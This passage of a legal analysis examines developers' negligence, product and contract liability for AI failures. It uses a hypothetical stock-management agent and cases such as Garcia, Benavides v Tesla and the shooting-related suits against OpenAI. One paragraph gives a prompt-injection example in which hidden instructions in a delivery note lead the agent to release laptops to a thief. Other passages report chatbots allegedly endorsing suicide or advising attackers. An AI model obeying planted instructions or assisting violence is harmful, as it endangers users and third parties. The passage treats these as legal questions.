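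Many people dislike the formula when the loss is someone's life, and a company that applies it coldly may anger a jury. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. There was evidence that Ford knew the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and had put off cheap repairs to save money. The formula is safest for a developer to use when the harms are financial and the customers share the savings.

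### What testing would have shown

A developer gains only limited protection from liability by not measuring a model's error rate. Under the rule on constructive knowledge, if a reasonable developer would have run a test, a court treats the developer as knowing what the test would have revealed.

In *Vacwell Engineering v BDH Chemicals* (1971), an English company sold a chemical in glass ampoules with a warning about harmful vapour. The chemical also reacted violently with water, and an explosion killed a scientist who was washing the ampoules. The seller didn't know about this danger. The recent reference books it had consulted did not mention it, but older ones did. The judge found the seller negligent for not researching the chemical properly. In the American asbestos case *Borel v Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeal court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they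 must test their products, and test them more when the danger is greater.

The Hand formula also applies to testing, because how much testing is reasonable depends on what the tests cost and what they might find. A developer that tried the stock agent in 1,000 long sessions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing the error, compared with 95% in 30,000 sessions. At a dollar a session, the larger test would cost $30,000 and amount to only 0.3% of a year's use. A developer that planned to sell the agent on this scale could hardly defend running only the smaller test. A start-up with a few hundred customers could defend it, because its agent would make very few errors and the larger test might cost more than the harm it prevented.

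A developer has even less excuse for not knowing about a flaw after release. With 10 million sessions a year, the agent makes about 83 errors in the first month. Some customers will complain, and a developer that doesn't read the complaints will still have constructive knowledge of the problem. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), which describes the UKJT statement, lists monitoring, testing and safeguards among the things English courts are likely to examine.

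The law professor Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but need not adopt new research that is not yet well established in practice. This distinction is hard to apply in AI because a method can go from a research paper to standard practice within months. A claimant would have to show what competitors were doing when the developer released the model, not at the time of the trial.

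### Standards and safety frameworks

Courts often consider industry practice when deciding what is reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force. The best known in the US is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. No law requires most companies to follow it, but a claimant can cite a developer's failure to do so, and a developer that followed it can cite this in its defence.

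However, following common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that missed weather reports because they had no working radio receivers. Most tugs had no receivers either, but the court found the owners at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that sank. Judge Hand, who also wrote that judgment, said "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Similarly, if every AI laboratory releases agents without an approval step, a jury could find all of them careless.

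Choi agrees that compliance with a standard is persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not automatically prove it, and doubts that the existing standards are precise enough to help much in deciding the question. The NIST framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer of the stock agent could follow the whole framework and still not know whether one error in 10,000 is acceptable.

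Choi suggests that AI may be better suited to the rule that American courts apply to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their profession. This rule would protect a developer that followed one respectable approach while competitors followed another, and it would require experts to testify about the industry's customs. The tugboat owners would not have been liable under it. The tugboat rule seems safer for the public, because the AI industry is young, has a few dominant companies, and has strong commercial reasons to release quickly.

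Fathom, an American group that wants expert bodies to keep standards of care up to date, is more worried about the jury process. Juries decide what was reasonable only after somebody is hurt, perhaps years after the developer made its choices, and by then the field has changed. Fathom doubts that companies would learn much from such verdicts about what to do next. This is a good argument for better standards, but it has less force against a claim over the stock agent, since a jury can understand a known error rate and the price of an approval step without knowing much about AI.

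Developers also write safety frameworks that describe the tests they will run and the safeguards they will add as models become more capable. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, but don't treat the rules as the legal standard. The frameworks concentrate on extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they often don't apply to an agent that overwrites stock records.

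Some claimants argue that a company that publicly promises safety takes on a duty to provide it. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) notes that courts have not accepted a broad duty based on such general statements, and predicts that the claims will depend on how specific the promise was and whether anyone relied on it. "We take safety seriously" would probably create no duty, but a specific promise such as "The agent always asks before changing a record" might.

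### Defective design in American law

American claimants can often argue that the product was defective instead of arguing about the developer's conduct. The defect may be in the manufacture of one item, in the warnings, or in the design. For a model with a known flaw, design matters most, because every copy has the same flaw.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. The approval step would be such a design for the stock agent. The comparison is then almost the same as in the Hand formula, which is why Choi considers most product liability law to be effectively negligence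 law.

The burden of proof can still affect the outcome. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A developer with a published error rate would need to use its own figures to justify selling the agent without the step.

Like negligence, product liability doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so it would help the injured warehouse worker but not the retailer. Some states are stricter. Arnold & Porter describe a December 2025 decision in which a federal court dismissed claims about addictive online gambling because New York law requires a physical injury.

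### Garcia v Character Technologies

These rules apply only to products, and software companies have long argued that they sell services. The leading test of that argument for AI is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on role-playing chatbots in the Character.AI app.

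In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The defendants had relied on the prevailing theory that software is not a product, but the court rejected this argument because the complaint traced the harm to the app's design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), the app was a product so long as the defect arose from its design. The ruling did not extend to claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations.

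The line between expressing ideas and designing a product is hard to draw for a chatbot, whose output is mostly conversation. It is easier to draw for a stock agent, because overwriting a record is hardly an expression of ideas and a missing approval step is clearly part of the design.

The judge also let the negligence claim proceed. According to Fathom, this was because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the inherent risks and so created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. That allegation supported a duty of care, but Garcia would still have had to prove breach.

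Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Winston & Strawn says the court found that the app is a product, while Arnold & Porter considers the question open. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the claim can continue, so the court could have ruled differently later. In July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to a George Mason University presentation (2026). The parties then settled, so the ruling is a first decision by one trial court, with persuasive authority.

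### AI as a product since Garcia

The Garcia ruling followed the method courts had used for social media. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the ruling extended this method, which looks at what a product does and how its makers designed it, to a standalone AI system. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a later social media trial against Meta and YouTube in which the court again separated liability for a product's design from liability for its content.

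Claims against AI companies have multiplied, but many of the rulings concern procedure. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused challenges to the claimants' pleadings, which delayed any decision there on whether ChatGPT is a product. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another claim against OpenAI, over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg. Courthouse News reported that the argument was about a parallel state court case.

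AI companies still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. In May 2026, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

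Claimants have adapted by challenging features around the model. In cases such as *Raine v OpenAI*, they argue that safer designs existed, including a firm refusal to discuss self-harm or an automatic end to conversations in a crisis. Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises defendants, expects these claims to depend on evidence that the alternatives were feasible. Focusing on such features is sensible because a missing safeguard is easier to explain to a jury than an alternative set of the billions of numbers inside a model.

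What the developer knew also matters in the newest claims. A suit filed on 4 November 2026 alleges that a Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. EdTech Law Center, which brought the suit, reports in *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the complaint alleges Google's executives knew the model was the company's most dangerous yet and released it anyway to catch up with competitors. No court has tested this allegation. If the claimant proves it, Google would have to explain which benefits justified the risk, and juries are unlikely to value beating a competitor to market.

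Congress could settle whether AI systems count as products. The proposed AI LEAD Act would classify certain systems as products and allow claims against both developers and deployers.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, in its definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. A substantial modification to an earlier model can count as a new product, so developers that replace their models every few months will soon come under the new directive.

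A claimant under the directive must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and how people can be expected to use it. They can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The EU's AI Act contains such rules for high-risk systems, but most of these will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Clyde & Co.

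The most important defence for AI is the development-risk defence. A producer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a producer that merely failed to look can't use the defence. Knowledge that became available after release also counts if the producer still controlled the product at the time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and updates it keeps control for a long time.

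A developer that has published a failure rate cannot use this defence, because it has already discovered the flaw. The stock agent's developer might reply that nobody could have discovered which session would go wrong. An English judge rejected a very similar argument under the 1985 directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew then that some donated blood carried the virus but had no test to find the infected bags. The judge held that the defence ends once the existence of the defect is known, even if nobody can detect it in a particular bag. Later English judges have disagreed with his reasoning on what makes a product defective, but his view of the defence fits AI failures closely.

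Even if the developer loses the defence, the claimant still has to prove that the agent was defective. People may not be entitled to expect a perfect stock agent, and a developer will argue that its published warnings lowered their expectations. The cost of an approval step matters less than in negligence because the directive doesn't list it among the relevant circumstances, though a court could still consider it.

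The directive also leaves out most business losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes, so the retailer would get nothing for its overwritten records.

### The UK's older Act

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 put the 1985 directive into British law, and Parliament has not followed the EU in extending the rules to software. Like the directive, the Act imposes liability without proof of carelessness, but only for products. According to Clyde & Co, the UKJT observes that English law has not generally regarded software as a product unless it is part of a physical item. Electricity is a product under the Act, but sending outputs as electrical signals does not make an AI system one. The Act is therefore likely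 to cover a smart fridge with AI inside, but unlikely to cover a chatbot.

If the injured warehouse worker's accident happened in Rotterdam and the developer released the agent after 9 December 2026, the worker could sue the developer without proving negligence, and the developer could not rely on the development-risk defence. In Felixstowe, the worker would have to prove negligence, and the developer could argue that the burden of the approval step outweighed its benefit. The Felixstowe worker would be in a stronger position if the retailer had bought a warehouse robot with the same agent built into it, because the robot is a product.

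## Is the developer responsible when someone else misuses the model?

Sometimes another person causes harm with a model, either by using it to commit a crime or by using it carelessly in conditions it handles badly. A developer sued over that harm will blame the other person. Lawyers call that person's conduct an intervening act, and it may break the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

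### When a wrongdoer breaks the chain

English law does not normally require people to protect strangers from criminals. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a company bought an empty cinema in Scotland. Vandals broke in and lit a fire that spread to the buildings next door. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable, because it did not know that vandals had been starting fires there and had no other reason to expect one.

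A defendant who controls the wrongdoer is more likely to be held responsible. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unattended. Seven escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers had control of the boys, who would obviously need a boat to get away. Lord Reid thought that another person's act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely to happen", and that a foreseeable possibility is not enough.

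Lord Reid's test is awkward to apply to AI, because the answer depends on whether the court considers one particular user or all users. Any given user of a popular chatbot is very unlikely to plan a killing with it, but at least one of several hundred million users is almost certain to try.

A defendant who creates a source of danger can also be liable for what others do with it. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a worker fell to his death while helping to break up an oil tanker in Bangladesh. His widow sued a British company involved in selling the tanker for scrap, arguing that it knew the ship would probably go to a yard with dangerous working practices. The Court of Appeal decided only that the claim could continue, because it was arguable that the company owed the worker a duty of care even though it did not run the yard.

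The chain of causation also survives when someone else's wrongdoing is what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his customer's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because the reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, another person's act does not excuse the defendant, even when it is a crime, if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless.

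Suppose another company keeps laptops in the retailer's warehouse. A thief sends the retailer a delivery note with instructions hidden in the text, and the stock agent follows them and releases the laptops to the thief. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and developers commonly test for it. If the developer left out an ordinary protection against hidden instructions, an American court would probably not accept the thief's crime as a defence, because the protection is partly meant to prevent theft. The laptops' owner would find it harder to win in England. The decorator already owed his customer a duty under their contract, but the laptops' owner has no contract with the developer and would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed it a duty.

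### The UKJT on narrow and general tools

In its legal statement, the UKJT expects courts to treat narrow tools and general-purpose models differently. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the UKJT's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The software's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would struggle to spot and that would cause harm. A developer that publishes how often its software misses a tumour knows that the errors exist, but the claimant would still need to prove that it knew, or should have known, that radiologists would struggle to spot them and that they would cause harm.

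According to Freshfields, the UKJT considers developers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable for harm from "insufficiently tested uses" as well as from unforeseeable ones. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to customers adapting the model for a new purpose without checking that it works. If it covers uses that the developer itself neglected to test, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less, which would contradict the rule that a company is treated as knowing what reasonable tests would have shown.

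The UKJT also thinks that an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. It relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who controlled a cryptocurrency's software owed duties to owners who said thieves had stolen their coins. A&O Shearman worries that this could discourage updates, but notes that a developer that stops updating risks more accidents and may breach any duty it already has. This matters more for AI than for most software, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change its behaviour for every customer at once.

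The UKJT considers it "not impossible" for a developer to be liable for deliberate misuse if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that the system could do certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. Pinsent Masons quote two exceptions from the statement, under which a developer may be liable for a bad actor's misuse if the AI was "obviously dangerous" or if the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it.

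### Developers and knife makers

The UKJT supports its view by comparing developers with knife manufacturers. A manufacturer presumably knows that some people will use its knives to commit crimes, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the UKJT suggests, since misusing an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. They still expect liability to be very rare, partly because English courts are reluctant to impose duties towards an unlimited class of people.

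A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a manufacturer has no control over a knife once it is sold. A developer that runs a chatbot receives every message and can refuse requests, review conversations or close accounts. It can therefore often prevent misuse, and the argument will be about whether it should have done so.

The developer resembles a shopkeeper more than a manufacturer. A shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling a kitchen knife to a stranger, unless the stranger has just threatened to stab his neighbour. American law calls selling to him anyway negligent entrustment. Since 2005 a federal statute has protected American gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over their customers' crimes, but a seller can still be sued for negligent entrustment if they know, or reasonably should know, that the buyer is likely to use the gun dangerously.

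The comparison also leaves out what developers learn from tests. Everyone knows what a knife can do, but outsiders may not know whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Those safeguards would be good evidence of reasonable care. A developer that got the same result and released the model without such safeguards would come close to the UKJT's exception. It might argue that the model was not "obviously" dangerous because only expert testers had found the danger, but this argument would be weak because the developer employed those testers.

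However, a developer that stores a conversation does not necessarily know what the user intends. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. An automated monitor that flags 90% of the planners and mistakenly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would produce 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one flagged user in 1,000 would be planning violence, so reporting them all to the police would be unfair to the innocent users and of little use to the police. A person who reads the flagged conversations can learn much more, and a developer that ignored its monitor's flags would struggle to argue that it could not have known.

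The knife comparison works better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw them or see how people use them, and users can often remove the safeguards by training the model further. Because the developer has little power to prevent misuse after release, its liability would depend mainly on whether it should have released the model. If its tests had found a serious danger, it would have to justify the release without pointing to later monitoring.

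### Benavides v Tesla

Juries have had few chances to decide whether a company must pay when someone uses its automated system outside the conditions it was meant for. The closest example is *Benavides v Tesla*, which concerns Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla told owners that the steering function was intended for controlled-access highways, which have no junctions or cross traffic, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere.

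In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on an ordinary road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla knew that drivers used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a lorry crossing a highway. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in September 2017 that the system had let him use it on such a road, and recommended that manufacturers limit these systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had not done so when McGee crashed 19 months later. General Motors was already selling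 a rival system that worked only on mapped highways, so a safer design was evidently feasible.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the speed that Autopilot had set. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, which left two-thirds of the responsibility with the driver. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award:

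| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

The compensation covers Tesla's share of the losses, because defendants in Florida generally pay only in proportion to their fault. An English court could have ordered Tesla to pay the whole loss and left Tesla to recover McGee's share from him. The punitive damages make up more than 80% of the total and depend on the jury's view of Tesla's conduct.

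Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had objected to the jury hearing chief executive Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement. When a company advertises a system as more capable than its manual suggests, jurors have a reason to blame the company if customers believe the advertising.

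Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Punitive damages would then be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

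The Chamber's argument is like that of the tugboat owners who had no radios, and it has the same weakness, which is that an industry's usual practice can be careless. It would be stronger if no manufacturer had found a way to restrict such a system.

If an AI developer reported that its agent becomes unreliable after an hour, saw in its logs that customers ran it for ten hours, and had an easy way to stop them, it would be in Tesla's position and could not expect a customer's carelessness to excuse it completely. But *Benavides* is weak authority for claims about chatbots, because nobody disputed that a car is a product and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The case also involved carelessness by McGee, and courts excuse companies much more readily when a customer intends the harm.

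### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on where and when he would find the most potential victims and which gun and ammunition to use, according to Fortune (2026). The authorities say he also learned from it that an attack can get more media attention if children are involved, PBS reports. No court has ruled on whether these conversations make OpenAI liable.

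Joshi says OpenAI knew this would happen because it had happened before, and "it was only a matter of time before it happened again". OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues in its motion to dismiss that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

Joshi is talking about the risk that some user will plan an attack with ChatGPT, which a company can foresee from earlier cases, while OpenAI is talking about one man's plan. OpenAI's description fits a claim that it should have warned someone, because nobody can warn the police about an unknown person. American courts are cautious about such claims anyway. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to hold that a psychiatrist had a duty to warn his patient's victim.

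OpenAI's ignorance of the man's plan is a weaker answer to the argument that ChatGPT should have refused to help, because the model can refuse without anyone at the company knowing who the user is. If a user really asked when a campus is busiest in the middle of a conversation about killing people there, the danger would have been clear from the conversation, and the general risk would be a good reason to train the model to refuse. OpenAI could reply that each question looked innocent when he asked it, and the order and wording of the messages would then matter a great deal.

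If OpenAI loses in Florida, it also faces a larger bill than Tesla's result might suggest. Florida's rule that each defendant pays only its own share of the damages does not apply to actions based on an intentional wrong. The state's supreme court has used that exception to stop a careless company from passing most of the damages on to a criminal. Joshi's *Complaint* names the accused man as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies, but he probably cannot pay much.

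Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed another suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). In October, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment's free speech protection does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No ruling on OpenAI's motions had emerged by early December.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

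In a second group of cases, the claimants can point to something OpenAI knew about a particular user. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI accepts that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. It told CBS News that it had considered alerting the police, but concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so because it posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

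One of the suits filed in April claims that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The claimants also say that several members of OpenAI's team recommended contacting the Canadian police, and that the company decided against it to protect its reputation. OpenAI says it applied its threshold and found the risk too low. If the claimants can prove their account, the question would be whether OpenAI ignored the judgment of its own staff, rather than whether it should have guessed a user's intentions.

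Plaintiffs would still have to establish that the developer had a duty to act on that knowledge. The leading American case, *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), concerned a patient who told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and then did. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *Thompson v County of Alameda*, four years later, a young offender had threatened to kill some unidentified child, and killed one within a day of the county releasing him. The same court refused to hold the county liable because there was no identifiable victim to warn.

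OpenAI will presumably argue that it is not a therapist and that, even if it were, *Thompson* protects it unless the shooter had identified her targets. The claimants can reasonably answer that the county in *Thompson* would have had to warn a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI needed only to contact the police about one person. OpenAI also controlled the service she was using. This resembles the officers' control over the boys in *Dorset Yacht* only to a limited extent, because OpenAI could shut her out of ChatGPT but could not stop her from leaving the house.

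Causation will also be difficult to prove. The claimants must show that a report to the police in June 2025 would probably have led them to prevent the attack the following February. A claim that ChatGPT helped or encouraged her avoids this problem, but leaves open whether she would have carried out the attack anyway. Mother Jones, an American magazine, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and advised her on how to improve it.

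The cases are before a federal court in California. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of country could also affect how much OpenAI would have to pay, because Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978 and Canadian punitive damages are usually far smaller than American ones. The provincial government supports the claimants and is now suing as well. When witnesses announced 30 new suits in September, Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge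 lawsuits*).

The court's most recent ruling concerns evidence, not liability. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She wrote that a central issue in the cases is how the chatbot responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI had cited a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but she held that the company had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. Where the law does apply, it lets a company report a user to the authorities if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death, so the law would be a weak excuse for not reporting a threat the company took seriously.

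Corley ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. The released conversations should help show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025. The claimants will need the company's internal messages to find out what the reviewers thought of them.

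## Which losses can a business recover when its AI supplier's model fails?

A business that loses money when an AI supplier's model fails will usually sue under its contract. To recover anything, it must prove a breach, and a model error isn't always a breach. If the supplier promised only to take reasonable care and did so, it hasn't breached the contract, even if its AI agent sometimes edits the wrong record.

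Suppose the stock agent's developer broke that promise by leaving out the hourly restarts, which would have prevented the error cheaply. The agent overwrote the retailer's record for garden heaters, so the system showed none in stock. Staff spent $12,000 restoring the records, and the retailer lost $18,000 of profit on heaters it could have sold. The retailer also missed a delivery date, so a hotel group cancelled an exclusive deal that would have earned the retailer $900,000. The developer had never heard of the deal.

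### Ordinary and special losses

English courts use the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a Court of Exchequer case, to decide which of these losses the developer must pay for. A steam mill in Gloucester stopped work when its engine shaft broke. The owners gave the shaft to a carrier to take to the engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier neglectfully delivered it late, and the owners sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle for several extra days.

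Under the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale*, a party that breaks a contract pays for two kinds of loss, which lawyers call its two limbs. The first limb covers losses that arise naturally from such a breach, in the usual course of things. The second covers losses that both parties can reasonably be supposed to have contemplated, when they made the contract, as a probable result of breaking it. The second limb usually applies because one party told the other about special circumstances.

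The mill owners lost. Baron Alderson pointed out that a miller who sends off a broken shaft may well have a spare, so a late delivery would not usually stop a mill. The owners had not told the carrier that their mill would stay shut.

Almost any customer with a wrong stock record has to correct it and loses some sales in the meantime, so the retailer's $30,000 loss falls under the first limb. The $900,000 loss could fall only under the second limb, but the retailer had told the developer nothing about the hotel deal.

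*Victoria Laundry v Newman Industries* (1949) is the closest English case. An engineering firm delivered a boiler to a laundry about five months late, knowing that the laundry wanted to use it at once. The laundry claimed lost profits from its ordinary business and from some unusually lucrative government dyeing contracts. The Court of Appeal let it recover the profits that the firm should have expected a laundry to make, including a general sum for dyeing work, but not the special profits from the government contracts, which the firm didn't know about.

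### How likely the loss must be

In *The Heron II* (1967), a ship carrying sugar to Basrah arrived nine days late, by which time the price had fallen. The House of Lords held the shipowner liable for the fall in price because the shipowner knew Basrah had a sugar market and should have realised that a merchant might want to sell there on arrival. Lord Reid asked whether the loss was "not unlikely" to result from the breach. He explained that the top card of a pack is not unlikely to be a diamond, at odds of three to one against, but few people would say the same of the nine of diamonds, at 51 to one.

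Negligence law allows recovery for less likely losses than contract law does. Lord Reid thought contract law should be stricter because a party can point out an unusual risk before signing, and the other side can then refuse it or charge for it. A pedestrian can't warn the driver who hits him in this way. The retailer can't avoid the stricter test by also suing in negligence, because the Court of Appeal held in *Wellesley Partners v Withers* (2015) that the contract test governs when the same duty of care exists in both contract and tort.

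The court asks how likely the loss was once the breach had happened, so the stock agent's error rate is easy to misapply. One wrong record in 10,000 sessions is much less likely than drawing the nine of diamonds, but that figure is only the chance of the error. Patel and Hoffmann (2021) explain in *Commercial case updates* that a court assumes the defendant had thought about the consequences of breaking the contract when it made it. Staff have to restore the record after nearly every such error, while a cancelled hotel deal might follow one error in several thousand.

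For this reason a system card gives the retailer only limited help with remoteness. The card proves that the developer expected the failure, which the court assumes anyway. If the card mentions customers having to repair their data, it may also show that the developer knew the usual consequences of such a failure. But because the card is written for every customer, it is very unlikely to show that the developer knew what this retailer stood to lose.

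As in negligence, the size of a loss matters much less than its type. In *Parsons v Uttley Ingham* (1978), a supplier installed a feed hopper on a pig farm and left its ventilator taped shut. The feed nuts inside went mouldy, and 254 pigs died of an infection that nobody would have expected mouldy nuts to cause. The Court of Appeal held the supplier liable. Two of the three judges reasoned that the supplier should have contemplated illness in the pigs as a serious possibility, and did not need to foresee how bad the illness would be. On that reasoning, if the stock error had spread through the database and cost $300,000 to put right, the developer would still be liable for that cost.

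The retailer could also cite *Parsons* for the hotel deal, arguing that lost profit is a single type of loss and that only the amount was surprising. *Victoria Laundry* weighs against this argument because the court distinguished ordinary profits from exceptional ones. Nobody has drawn an exact line between a larger loss and a different type of loss, and a similar problem made *Hughes* and *Doughty* hard to reconcile in negligence.

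American courts apply much the same rule. Under section 351 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party that breaches a contract does not owe damages for a loss that it had no reason to foresee, when the contract was made, as a probable result of the breach. A loss can be foreseeable because it follows in the ordinary course of events or because of special circumstances that the party had reason to know. Under the official commentary, foreseeing some loss of the same general kind is not enough, which makes losses from the hotel deal harder to recover. The section also lets a court refuse lost profits, even foreseeable ones, if full compensation would be disproportionate. A developer facing a $900,000 claim over a service with a small monthly fee would ask the court to do that.

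### What the developer knew, and when

Both limbs of the test depend on what the party in breach knew, or must be taken to have known, as Lord Walker explained in *Jackson v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2005). The bank had mistakenly sent an importer's customer a document showing the importer's mark-up, and the customer began buying direct. The House of Lords restored an award for several years of lost profit.

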